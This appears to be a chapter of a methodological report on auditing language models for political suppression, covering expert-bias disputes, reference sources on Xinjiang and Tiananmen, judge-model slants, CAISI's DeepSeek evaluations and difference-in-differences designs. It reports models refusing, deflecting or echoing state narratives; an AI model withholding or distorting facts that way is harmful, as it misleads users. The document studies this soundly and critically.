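The model corrects for differences between experts, but it has trouble correcting a bias they all share. This problem became central to a dispute when Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), questioned whether the world had become less democratic over the previous decade. Average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had declined modestly, but Little and Meng suspected that years of alarming news had led the experts to score more harshly.

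Little and Meng compared the scores with indicators they considered objective, meaning qualified people with the same information would code them the same way. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen. Attempts to evade term limits showed no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments were jailing more journalists but fewer were being murdered. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods, such as pressure on the media, but argue that these methods, if successful, should help them win elections.

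V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, where they argue that an indicator can be objective and still measure the wrong thing. For example, anyone can check whether a country has "Democratic" in its name, but that test would count North Korea as a democracy. Little and Meng's index would count Turkey's adoption of term limits as progress, even though its president was centralising power at the time. Supposedly objective data also involve judgement. In one of the election datasets Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on 83% of cases on average, and on as few as 58% for some indicators.

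Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs that experts had become more pessimistic in general. That should lower scores almost everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 V-Dem recorded a clear decline in 32 countries, a clear improvement in 11 and no clear change in more than 100. Experts who had grown harsher might also have lowered their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% changed any, and those who did weren't consistently more negative. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because someone can become stricter about new events without revising old scores. Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably can't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter together.

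*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and the others did the reverse. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), those who answered the global question first rated their own country at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference is not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with an effect as large as 0.11.

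In the same survey, experts who had first considered the state of global democracy rated restaurant quality in their own country significantly lower than other experts did (0.63 against 0.71). Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their mood from affecting their judgments in their own subject. That is possible, but the estimates for democracy and restaurants overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that mood affects experts' ratings of democracy less. Changing the order of two questions is also a weak test of how years of bad news might affect ratings. Several of the researchers had signed the V-Dem reply, so independent replication would be useful.

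Other evidence also suggests that any bias is small. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that, among experts who rate American democracy, those who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest. But in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) found no decline or a modest one using a measure built from observable indicators. Two of them had also signed the V-Dem reply. Because the average decline in the expert scores is modest, even a small shared bias could explain part of it. If an auditor asks a model whether democracy is declining worldwide, the reference should therefore give both kinds of evidence, and the auditor shouldn't treat the answer "only slightly" as suppression.

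### Experts who cannot speak freely

Fear is a more serious source of shared bias in an audit of suppression. As with historians under censorship, experts who risk prison may repeat the censor's version, but excluding them leaves a panel of foreigners and exiles. The government can then fairly say that nobody living in the country took part.

V-Dem's adjustments don't correct for experts who are afraid to criticise their own government. Such an expert can still rate an invented government honestly, so her vignette scores will look normal and the model won't correct her favourable rating of her own country. The reliability estimate could make the bias worse, because the model gives less weight to experts whose scores move in the opposite direction from the others'. If four frightened experts report that censorship has eased and a fifth honestly reports that it has tightened, the model may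 discount the fifth.

Anonymous coding is the most direct response, and there is some evidence that it works. In V-Dem's data, Bush and Platas found that national experts in staunchly authoritarian countries were, if anything, more critical than foreign ones. If fear or censored information were shaping most of their ratings, one would expect them to be less critical. But people who agree to rate their government for a foreign project may already be critical of that government, and some may live abroad. Anonymity also makes the panel harder to check. To protect its experts, V-Dem did not tell Bush and Platas where the foreign raters lived, or any rater's age or gender. In a small field, a few such details could identify someone.

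Exiled scholars can usually publish under their own names, and they know the language and often have first-hand knowledge of the events. But their knowledge of current conditions becomes dated, and they may share a grievance against the government. The government may also still be able to pressure them through relatives at home.

The auditor can also report each country's experts separately. If 95% of experts elsewhere say that a massacre happened and 10% of those in the accused country do, readers can see the split instead of an average that describes neither group. But the auditor then has no single reference, and a model could match one group or the other whatever it answered. To decide whose answers to discount, the auditor would need a measure of how freely experts can speak. The press-freedom index that Waight and colleagues used could help, but it too relies partly on expert judgement.

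These responses work better together. An auditor could collect answers anonymously, report residents, exiles and foreigners separately, and discount the residents' answers only on subjects where the law or past prosecutions show that dissent is dangerous. That would keep Chinese experts on a panel about air pollution, for example, while treating their public agreement about Tiananmen as uninformative.

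### Verdicts of courts and international bodies

A court or a United Nations body can examine evidence without polling experts who are afraid to answer. Unlike a panel of experts, it is a single institution that decides under its own rules, usually publishes its reasons, and can act only within its powers. A court may have to reject a claim that experts could call probably true, because the evidence falls short of its standard of proof.

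In 2007, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide. It also accepted that mass killings had taken place elsewhere in Bosnia, but found that nobody had proved the intent that genocide requires. An auditor would be misreading the judgment if they took it to mean that those other killings hadn't happened.

No international court has ruled on China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and none is likely to soon. China does not accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention, and it has not joined the International Criminal Court. The Uyghur Tribunal, a private panel in London, found in December 2021 that China had committed genocide through measures to prevent births, but no state had given it legal authority. An auditor who wants an official verdict therefore has to choose among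 verdicts with less authority than an international court ruling.

The UN human rights office published an assessment on 31 August 2022, which its staff based on Chinese government documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. They concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations, and that the scale of arbitrary and discriminatory detention "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". They made no finding of genocide. China rejected the assessment as disinformation. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council, whose members are states, voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate it. Because the vote was only about whether to hold a debate, it isn't evidence for or against the staff's findings.

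The United States went further on 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo determined that China was committing genocide and crimes against humanity. The Biden administration kept that position. *Foreign Policy* reported in February 2021 that the State Department's own lawyers had found too little evidence to prove genocide. The determination is good evidence of the American government's position, but weaker evidence that the finding is correct, because the United States is China's main rival and did not publish the detailed reasoning that a court would.

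Groups of states have also taken sides on Xinjiang by letter. In July 2019, 22 states, most of them Western, wrote to the Human Rights Council about credible reports of large-scale arbitrary detention and surveillance there. Within days, 37 others, including Russia, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, praised China's counter-terrorism measures and said China was protecting human rights in the region. An auditor who counted signatures would find 63% in China's favour, although more than two-thirds of UN members had signed neither letter. Governments sign such letters because of trade and alliances as well as evidence. Qatar signed the second letter and then withdrew, saying it wished to remain neutral.

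Suppose a model answers that China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, that this may amount to crimes against humanity, and that governments disagree about whether it is genocide. The result depends on which verdict the auditor uses:

| Source | Reference answer | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| UN human rights office | Serious violations, possibly crimes against humanity, with no finding of genocide | Accurate |
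| US determination | Genocide and crimes against humanity | Understates the crimes |
| Letter from 22 states | Credible reports of mass arbitrary detention and surveillance | Accurate on detention, but adds legal labels |
| Letter from 37 states | Successful counter-terrorism that protects human rights | Falsely accuses China |

The UN assessment is the best of the four for establishing what happened, because UN staff published their evidence and reasoning. It is less useful for the genocide label because they made no finding on it, so the reference still has to include who applies that label and China's denial. A model might describe only "vocational training centres" in Chinese but state as fact in English that China committed genocide. An auditor using this reference would fault the Chinese answer for omitting the detentions and the English answer for presenting a disputed legal label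 as established.

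## How the choice of reference carries the auditor's politics into the finding

In the Xinjiang example, the same answer passed or failed depending on which official verdict the auditor used. An auditor who already believed that China was committing genocide would probably have chosen the American determination, and one who distrusted Washington would not. The auditor's prior, meaning what they already believed about the dispute, can also affect the finding through the choice of questions, how far an answer can depart from the reference before it fails, and the choice of person or model to judge the answers.

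### Questions that look for one kind of fault

Estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 avoids sensitive subjects vary widely. The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls* cites an East Asia Forum article that says R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of prompts on politically sensitive topics in China. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found about 13% on its 646 topics, counting both of its types of censorship. The two figures are based on different definitions, so the choice of questions may explain only part of the difference. But an auditor who wanted a high or low number could still change the result a lot by choosing which questions to ask.

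*R1dacted* tested DeepSeek-V3 only on prompts that R1 had censored, so R1's censorship rate on that set is 100% by design. V3's much lower rate on the same prompts therefore doesn't show how the two models compare in general. A fair comparison would need prompts chosen without looking at either model's answers.

Some audits can detect a slant in only one direction. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes. This method can reasonably test whether a chatbot repeats Beijing's falsehoods, but not whether it also repeats false accusations against China. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English and both Chinese scripts. The researchers took their questions from Chinese-language news and removed names, dates and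 places to make them neutral. But they scored the answers only for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States, so American propaganda or hostility to China in OpenAI's answers would not have raised either score.

Pan and Xu mostly took their questions from the censors' own choices. An auditor who can't do this can at least write questions that would embarrass each government involved in a dispute.

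### The baseline and the pass mark

Even when an audit doesn't define correct answers, the auditor's politics can affect the finding through the choice of baseline models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no ground truth because it measures how far a model's answers deviate from those of a group of baseline models. On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly more than the baselines did. The researchers note that their baselines were mostly Western and that Eastern ones could have given different results.

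Another result from the same study depends less on that choice. A version of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not show the extra deviation. Since the researchers compared both versions with the same baselines, a Western slant in the baselines could not by itself explain the difference between them.

The Taiwan questions in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) show the effect of choosing one side's position as the standard. The researchers gave each model ten prompts, including "Is Taiwan a country?", and marked each answer as a pass or a fail. All six Chinese models failed the benchmark. A researcher who used Beijing's position as the standard could have failed many of the answers that passed.

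The pass mark also affects the result. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, while another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English. All six failed under the benchmark's rule, but MiniMax would have passed in both languages if the pass mark had been 5.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026), writing for the model-testing company Vals AI, is unusually open about his standard. He scores answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively from "a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority. Readers who don't share that perspective can allow for it. The definition also counts agreement with official positions that are true. For example, any accurate model would agree with Beijing that the UN General Assembly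 gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971, so a positive score is not enough to show suppression. Ozerov's results are mixed, and one Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when he asked whether China violates human rights.

An auditor can also easily favour one model without noticing if they read the answers before deciding how far an answer may depart from the reference. Suppose a reference on Xinjiang has four elements: mass detention, surveillance, measures to prevent births, and the dispute over genocide. An answer that covers three passes if the auditor requires most of them but fails if the auditor requires all four. Leaving out the detentions misleads a reader far more than leaving out the dispute over genocide, so the elements need different weights. The auditor should set the weights and the pass mark before collecting any answers.

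### Judge models and their slants

Few auditors can read thousands of long answers, so many use a judge model, often a Western one. Sometimes the judge comes from the same developer as a model under test. Noels and colleagues used a Gemini model to score a panel that included Gemini, and Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4o sort its own replies. A judge that shares the audited model's training may also share its gaps, and so accept answers that omit facts it would also omit.

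Most evidence on judges' politics concerns the left-right divide in domestic politics. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers on 11 political orientation tests. In another, 76% of 43 models preferred the Democrats in the 2024 American presidential race. A 2025 test with 2,500 political statements put every model left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. But researchers designed many such tests for people, and a model that prefers Democrats may still judge an answer about Tiananmen accurately.

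On China, an American judge model could even favour the Chinese government's position. The American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses Featured in Politico* describes a study in which the Washington think tank found signs of bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in five popular models. Several of them called the 1989 massacre an "incident" or a "clash" and left out that the army had killed civilians. A judge model that describes the massacre this way might pass a Chinese model's answer that does the same.

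*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested its judges directly. The researchers chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had leaned in different directions in the team's earlier tests. The judges scored three control answers, with positive numbers meaning left-leaning.

| Control answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clearly left-leaning | 50.1 |
| Balanced | 15.5 |
| Clearly right-leaning | −62.3 |

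The judges could easily tell the three answers apart, but an auditor who treated zero as neutral would have called the balanced answer left-leaning. The judges agreed closely with one another in the main test (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that doesn't show they were neutral. The "balanced" answer may also have leaned slightly left, and the auditor would need another reference to find out.

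One way round this problem is to study only changes in a judge's scores. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) averaged the scores of an OpenAI, a Google and an Alibaba model, and reported how far an answer's score moved when the conversation changed. The researchers assume that any bias in the judges stays about the same across conditions, in which case it cancels out. That assumption is riskier in a cross-language audit. If *j*(L) is the judge's error on answers in language L, then

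measured gap = true gap + [*j*(Chinese) − *j*(English)].

If a judge read official Chinese phrases as ordinary formal prose but recognised their English translations as propaganda, the gap would look smaller than it is.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses relative scores more safely. The researchers strengthened or weakened a feature inside Chinese models that seemed to control agreement with China's government. Claude Opus 4.1 then scored the models' answers to 30 prompts at each of 17 strengths. Because the prompts were the same at every strength, a constant bias in Claude's scores would not create a difference between strengths.

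*Poli-Bias* (2026) did more to check whether the choice of judge mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts, scored five kinds of bias from 0 to 3, and named the country that any inconsistency favoured. It never scored another Anthropic model. The researchers repeated the scoring with GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, and got consistent rankings and the same main conclusions. Hiding the countries' identities from the judge changed the scores only slightly, and human annotators agreed reasonably well with Claude. This is good evidence that an American slant in the judge did not produce the results, though the two judges may share some biases.

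A judge's scores can also depend on how the auditor writes the instructions. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that even advanced models give different scores depending on the order of the scoring rubric, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to a reference answer.

Categories that require interpretation leave the most room for a judge's prior views. Frank had people review 128 Chinese-language answers to sensitive questions. The reviewers largely agreed about propaganda, factual accuracy and refusals but disagreed about evasion, as did his AI judges. A two-sided answer about Taiwan's status may look evasive to a reader who thinks the matter is settled and careful to one who doesn't.

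### How the errors change a comparison

All these choices can make an audit miss suppressed answers or flag unsuppressed ones that merely differ from the reference. Let *s* be the true share of suppressed answers, *m* the share of those that the reference fails to catch, and *f* the share of unsuppressed answers that differ from the reference anyway. The audit then flags

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

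Suppose an auditor uses a Western reference to compare a Chinese model, A, with a Western model, B. The reference exposes all of A's suppression, but it also leads the auditor to flag many of A's unsuppressed answers because they emphasise different things from the reference. B was trained on text much like the reference, so few of its unsuppressed answers differ from it. But the reference leaves out most of what B suppresses, so the audit misses most of B's suppression.

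| | *s* | *m* | *f* | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 40.5% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.9% |

The auditor would correctly report that A suppresses answers more often than B, but would give the ratio as 14 when the true ratio is 6.

Equal error rates also distort the ratio. If *m* is 0 and *f* is 0.05 for both models, the audit flags 33.5% of A's answers and 9.75% of B's, a ratio of 3.4. False alarms add a similar number of percentage points to both rates, which is a much larger proportional increase for the model with the lower rate. The difference in percentage points is more accurate in this case, at 23.75 against a true 25, so an auditor should report both rates as well as their ratio.

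With estimates of *m* and *f* for each model, the auditor can recover the true share:

*s* = (flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For model A, this gives (0.405 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.30. To estimate *m* and *f*, people have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers against a reference of their own, so the calculation makes the auditor's assumptions visible but can't remove them.

### The US government's audits of Chinese models

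Comparisons of this kind can influence policy, especially when a government makes them. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three DeepSeek models. It compared them with four American reference models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

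The evaluation used 190 free-response questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice the American rate in English and four to six times as high in Chinese. "Four times as many" is a fair summary for an American reader only if that reader plans to use DeepSeek in both languages.

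Small error rates could also change this ratio considerably. Suppose the audit measured rates of 12% and 3%, a ratio of 4, and that it missed nothing but wrongly flagged 2% of sound answers from both models. The true rates would then be about 10.2% and 1.0%, a ratio of 10, so "four times" would be too low. If it made that mistake only with DeepSeek's answers, the true ratio would be about 3.4, so "four times" would be too high.

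The reference here is a list of wrong answers. Such a list works well for finding propaganda but less well for omissions, because an answer that left out the killings in Beijing without repeating any listed narrative could score as clean. It also matters who wrote the list. NIST says that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. Two months earlier, a Reuters story published in The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* had described a similar project by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials put standard lists of questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English, then scored whether each model engaged with a question and how closely its answer followed Beijing's talking points.

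CAISI counted an answer as following Beijing if it supported China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. An official position on sovereignty isn't false in the way that a denial of the Tiananmen killings is, so a score that combines the two mixes disagreement with falsehood. To judge how much of CAISI's result has this problem, a reader needs each narrative and the reason for calling it misleading, as well as a description of the method.

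In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using an expanded set of questions and narratives. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this a censorship result, although agreeing with a talking point is suppression only if the model withholds or distorts something. Because CAISI used the same kind of score in all four languages, it didn't have to treat the English answers as correct. CAISI notes that the new scores are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's scores in the September report.

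Later evaluations have concentrated on other risks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general and cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards, but has no section on party narratives. The published narrative results therefore describe models from 2025. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, still makes a broader claim about Chinese models, writing that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model", and recommends action by the Department of Commerce. CAISI's results don't support such a steady trend. In December 2025, CAISI still described DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May of that year, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although it had also tested DeepSeek's V3.1, from August.

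### Criticism and defence of the evaluations

The September evaluation had an openly political purpose. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for tests of Chinese models' capabilities and their alignment with state narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that foreign AI is dangerous to rely on. CAISI's stated tasks include representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The agency therefore had an institutional interest in the result, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

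Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece". He makes uncensored models and strongly supports open-source AI, so he also has an interest. Among his objections are that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce and that it did not test American models for American bias. The second is more serious, because the American models served as references on questions about China, where their developers have least reason to fear their own government. Tests on other subjects may well find bias in them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares DeepSeek with the American chatbot Grok, for example. Hartford is wrong to suggest that CAISI ignored other open models, since its references included gpt-oss.

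Hartford doesn't deny that DeepSeek echoes party narratives. He says this is unsurprising in a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese censorship law, and that it isn't a security vulnerability. His dispute with CAISI on this point is mostly about what the finding means.

There is a good case for CAISI's work. A government may reasonably want to know whether its citizens are using models that repeat a rival government's propaganda, and this doesn't require an equal study of its own propaganda. CAISI put the same questions to American models and showed that the American models' rate was low but not zero. It also ran the models from downloaded weights, which rules out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the cause. Anyone with enough computing power can download the same models and test them with different questions. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored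 in English, Spanish and Arabic, a result that made the overall picture less alarming.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions about DeepSeek. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai that also show R1-0528 to be the most tightly controlled DeepSeek version up to that point. *Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that Chinese models steer opinion as well as refusing questions. According to CEPA, an Estonian report found that DeepSeek inserted China's official positions into answers about the war in Ukraine without being asked. But Sweden, Estonia and the United States are allies with similar worries about China and Russia, so by Tucker's standard for consensus, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between governments with opposed interests would be.

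### A Chinese benchmark with the opposite standard

The exact reverse would be a Chinese or Russian government audit of American models for American propaganda. The auditors might ask GPT and Claude about civilian deaths in American drone strikes, in English and in Pashto, and count how often the models repeated the Pentagon's account. Published examples are hard to find, apart from informal ones such as Valery Fadeyev's comparison of Alice with ChatGPT.

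CNSafe, a Chinese safety test, is a partial counterpart. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists its five categories of unsafe content. The first, content that contravenes "core socialist values", largely matches what the Interim Measures prohibit. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

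Suppose two models are asked about June 1989, and one describes soldiers shooting civilians while the other declines to answer. An auditor looking for suppression would flag the refusal. A scorer who applied CNSafe's first category strictly might understand both answers the same way as the auditor but call the refusal safe and the description a failure.

CNSafe tests whether an answer is acceptable under China's rules, and an answer can break those rules and still be true. CAISI, however, calls the narratives on its list inaccurate or misleading, so it has to support that claim with evidence.

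### The objection that every reference is political

A relativist would say that this difference is superficial. Somebody always chooses the reference, whether an American agency, a regulator in Beijing or a committee of historians, and each describes its own view as the facts. In this view, an auditor who finds suppression has found only that a model disagrees with the auditor's side.

The objection is partly right about labels and sovereignty claims. When a benchmark fails a model for repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan, the score mainly records a disagreement. But although every reference reflects somebody's choices, some are more partial than others. A reference that attributes one position to Beijing and another to Taipei still depends on someone's decision about whom to include, but it contains much less of the auditor's own view than one that states either position as fact. Auditors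 can also measure some kinds of partiality, as *Poli-Bias* did by changing judges and hiding the countries' names.

Auditors can also use evidence to rank references on many factual questions. If a model outputs the claim that no civilians died in Beijing in June 1989, an auditor can contradict it without a Western source, because the mayor of Beijing acknowledged more than 200 civilian deaths. Anyone who calls CAISI's list biased already accepts that some references are fairer or more accurate than others. Relativists could reject any such ranking by arguing that standards of evidence are political too, much as Bertucio argued about what a society counts as reasonable, but they would then have no grounds for calling the list biased.

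Some evidence of suppression does not depend on a reference answer. China's Interim Measures require providers to prevent certain political content, and Reuters notes that Beijing "makes no secret" of policing its models. An auditor can learn from the law that Chinese companies have a duty to suppress answers without first deciding what a correct answer about Taiwan would be. The law doesn't show whether a company suppressed a particular answer or how often it suppresses answers, but it makes suppression a much more likely explanation when a model refuses a prohibited subject.

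Evidence from a model's behaviour can strengthen that explanation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that one Chinese model's interface returned an error when asked for the date of Taiwan's National Day. R1 wrote in its reasoning that it "must accurately convey" the core position of the One China principle. Frank found that Chinese models refused to discuss Tiananmen however mildly he phrased the question, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the questions became more intense. A reader can accept all three observations without taking a side on Taiwan or trusting an American account of Tiananmen.

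The argument from legal mandates applies to every country. If the United States required developers to withhold criticism of its government, an auditor could cite that law in the same way when GPT or Claude refused to answer a question about the US government.

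## Audit designs that use several references

An auditor measuring how often a model suppresses answers still has to choose references. Combining several can cancel some of their errors, or at least show how much a finding depends on the choice of reference.

### Differences of differences

An auditor can combine the English reference with a comparison model by measuring the cross-language gap in both models and subtracting one gap from the other. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and use it to estimate the effects of policies. Suppose two models refuse sensitive questions at these rates:

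| | Chinese | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 36% | 20% | 16 points |
| Comparison model | 4% | 1% | 3 points |

The comparison model refuses 3 points more often in Chinese. This gap is an estimate of how much more often any model would refuse in Chinese, for instance because it can answer fewer questions in that language. Subtracting it from the audited model's 16-point gap leaves 13 points that are specific to the audited model.

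Suppose the audited model also refuses 36% of the questions in English. Its gap between the two languages is then zero, and subtracting the comparison model's gap of 3 points gives −3, as if the audited model suppressed slightly less in Chinese. Yet it refuses 32 points more than the comparison model in Chinese and 35 points more in English. The calculation fails because it assumes that the audited model suppresses nothing in English. Suppression that affects both languages equally cancels out, as it does with the English reference alone.

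Real models can behave somewhat like this. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the models whether they agreed with statements about seven issues between the United States and China. They scored the answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), and reversed each statement half the time so that a model that agreed with everything would score zero. All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. The Chinese models were also 0.87 more pro-China than the American ones. But the shift between languages was fairly similar in the two groups. From the published figures, a difference of differences would be about 0.4 at most, less than half the gap between Chinese and American models.

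The method also assumes that, without suppression, both models' refusals would rise by the same number of points. This assumption can fail even on questions with little political content. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined which country's institutions seven models default to. The models mostly defaulted to China's institutions in Chinese and to those of the United States in English, but without extra instructions the Chinese models were more divided in English. An American model's gap would therefore be a poor estimate of a Chinese model's ordinary gap. A third language can help test whether a gap is specific to one pair of languages, which is why Waight and colleagues changed their comparison language. Guey and colleagues used Portuguese and found a shift of only 0.12 from English, about a seventh of the Mandarin shift.

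The result also depends on whether the auditor compares changes in percentage points or in ratios. In the table, the comparison model refuses four times as often in Chinese as in English, while the audited model refuses only 1.8 times as often. If a fourfold increase is normal, the audited model should refuse 80% of the time in Chinese, so its actual rate of 36% looks unusually low. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the assumption of equal change can hold on one scale and fail on the other, and that theory often doesn't settle which scale is right. The auditor should choose a scale before seeing the answers and publish the underlying rates.

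*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, describes ways to test how far the assumption can fail before a result disappears. For the result here to disappear, the audited model's ordinary gap would have to be 16 points, more than five times the comparison model's.

The main drawback is lower precision, because each subtraction adds sampling error. If each of the four rates came from 145 questions asked once, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points for the 13-point difference and about 8 points for the audited model's Chinese rate alone.

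### What control topics add

Control topics let the auditor compare subjects as well as languages. Suppose the model that refuses 36% of sensitive questions in both languages refuses 6% of control questions in each. The comparison model refuses 1% of control questions in each language, 4% of sensitive questions in Chinese, and 1% of sensitive questions in English. After subtracting each model's control rate, the audited model's excess is (36 − 6) − (4 − 1) = 27 points in Chinese and (36 − 6) − (1 − 1) = 30 points in English. Comparing only the model's refusal rates on sensitive questions across languages would miss this suppression, because the rates are the same.

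An audit should keep its control questions out of the sensitive set, because overlap shrinks the measured difference between the two. Pan and Xu compared refusals on their 30 less-sensitive questions with refusals on all 145, which include those 30. If a model refused 60% of the 145 and 20% of the 30, this comparison would show a difference of 40 points. But the model would have refused 81 of the other 115 questions, or about 70%, so the difference between the two separate groups would be 50 points.

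A small set of controls can also give misleading results. Frank's first screen, with a sample of eight, suggested political discrimination even in models from outside China. In his later results, discrimination specific to the Chinese Communist Party was concentrated in Chinese models.

Even with well-matched controls, the result depends on which models are compared. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* paired 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, two permissive American models, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

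Their test of the same political requests set in different places gave clearer results. The table shows refusals in English.

| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, by 22.9 points. The Chinese models' increase was 62.1 points, which is about 39 points larger. An auditor who looked only at the Chinese models would have attributed their entire increase to their developers.

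In Chinese, the Chinese models' 62-point increase shrank to about 20 points, partly because they deflected more, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting deflections as non-compliance made the increase in Chinese larger, but a gap between the languages remained. A difference of differences therefore needs a measure that covers every form of non-compliance. Otherwise, a switch from one form to another will look like a change in the total amount.

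### Scoring against several references

The auditor can also score one set of answers against several references and publish every result. Statisticians do something similar in a multiverse analysis, repeating a study for each reasonable way of preparing the data. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display such results, traces the idea to a 2016 article by Steegen and colleagues. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains a related method, specification-curve analysis, in which researchers plot the estimates in order of size and show the choices behind each one. The number of versions grows quickly, and *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran one study of text measurement under 960 combinations of choices.

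An audit can learn a lot from four. This invented example shows the share of each reference's elements that a model's answers leave out.

| Reference | June 1989, Chinese / English | Gap | Taiwan's status, Chinese / English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 70% / 20% | +50 | 55% / 20% | +35 |
| Panel of Chinese and Western models | 45% / 20% | +25 | 35% / 30% | +5 |
| Scholarship, with attributed positions | 65% / 30% | +35 | 50% / 40% | +10 |
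| Chinese government statements | 40% / 25% | +15 | 10% / 55% | −45 |

The Chinese answers about June 1989 omit more than the English ones whichever reference the auditor uses, even the government's own statements, because officials acknowledged civilian deaths that the model leaves out. The gap ranges from 15 to 50 points depending on the reference, so the auditor can be much more confident of its direction than its size. On Taiwan, the direction of the gap also depends on the reference. The auditor can report that the Chinese answers follow Beijing's account more closely, but can't say that they are less complete without defending a particular reference.

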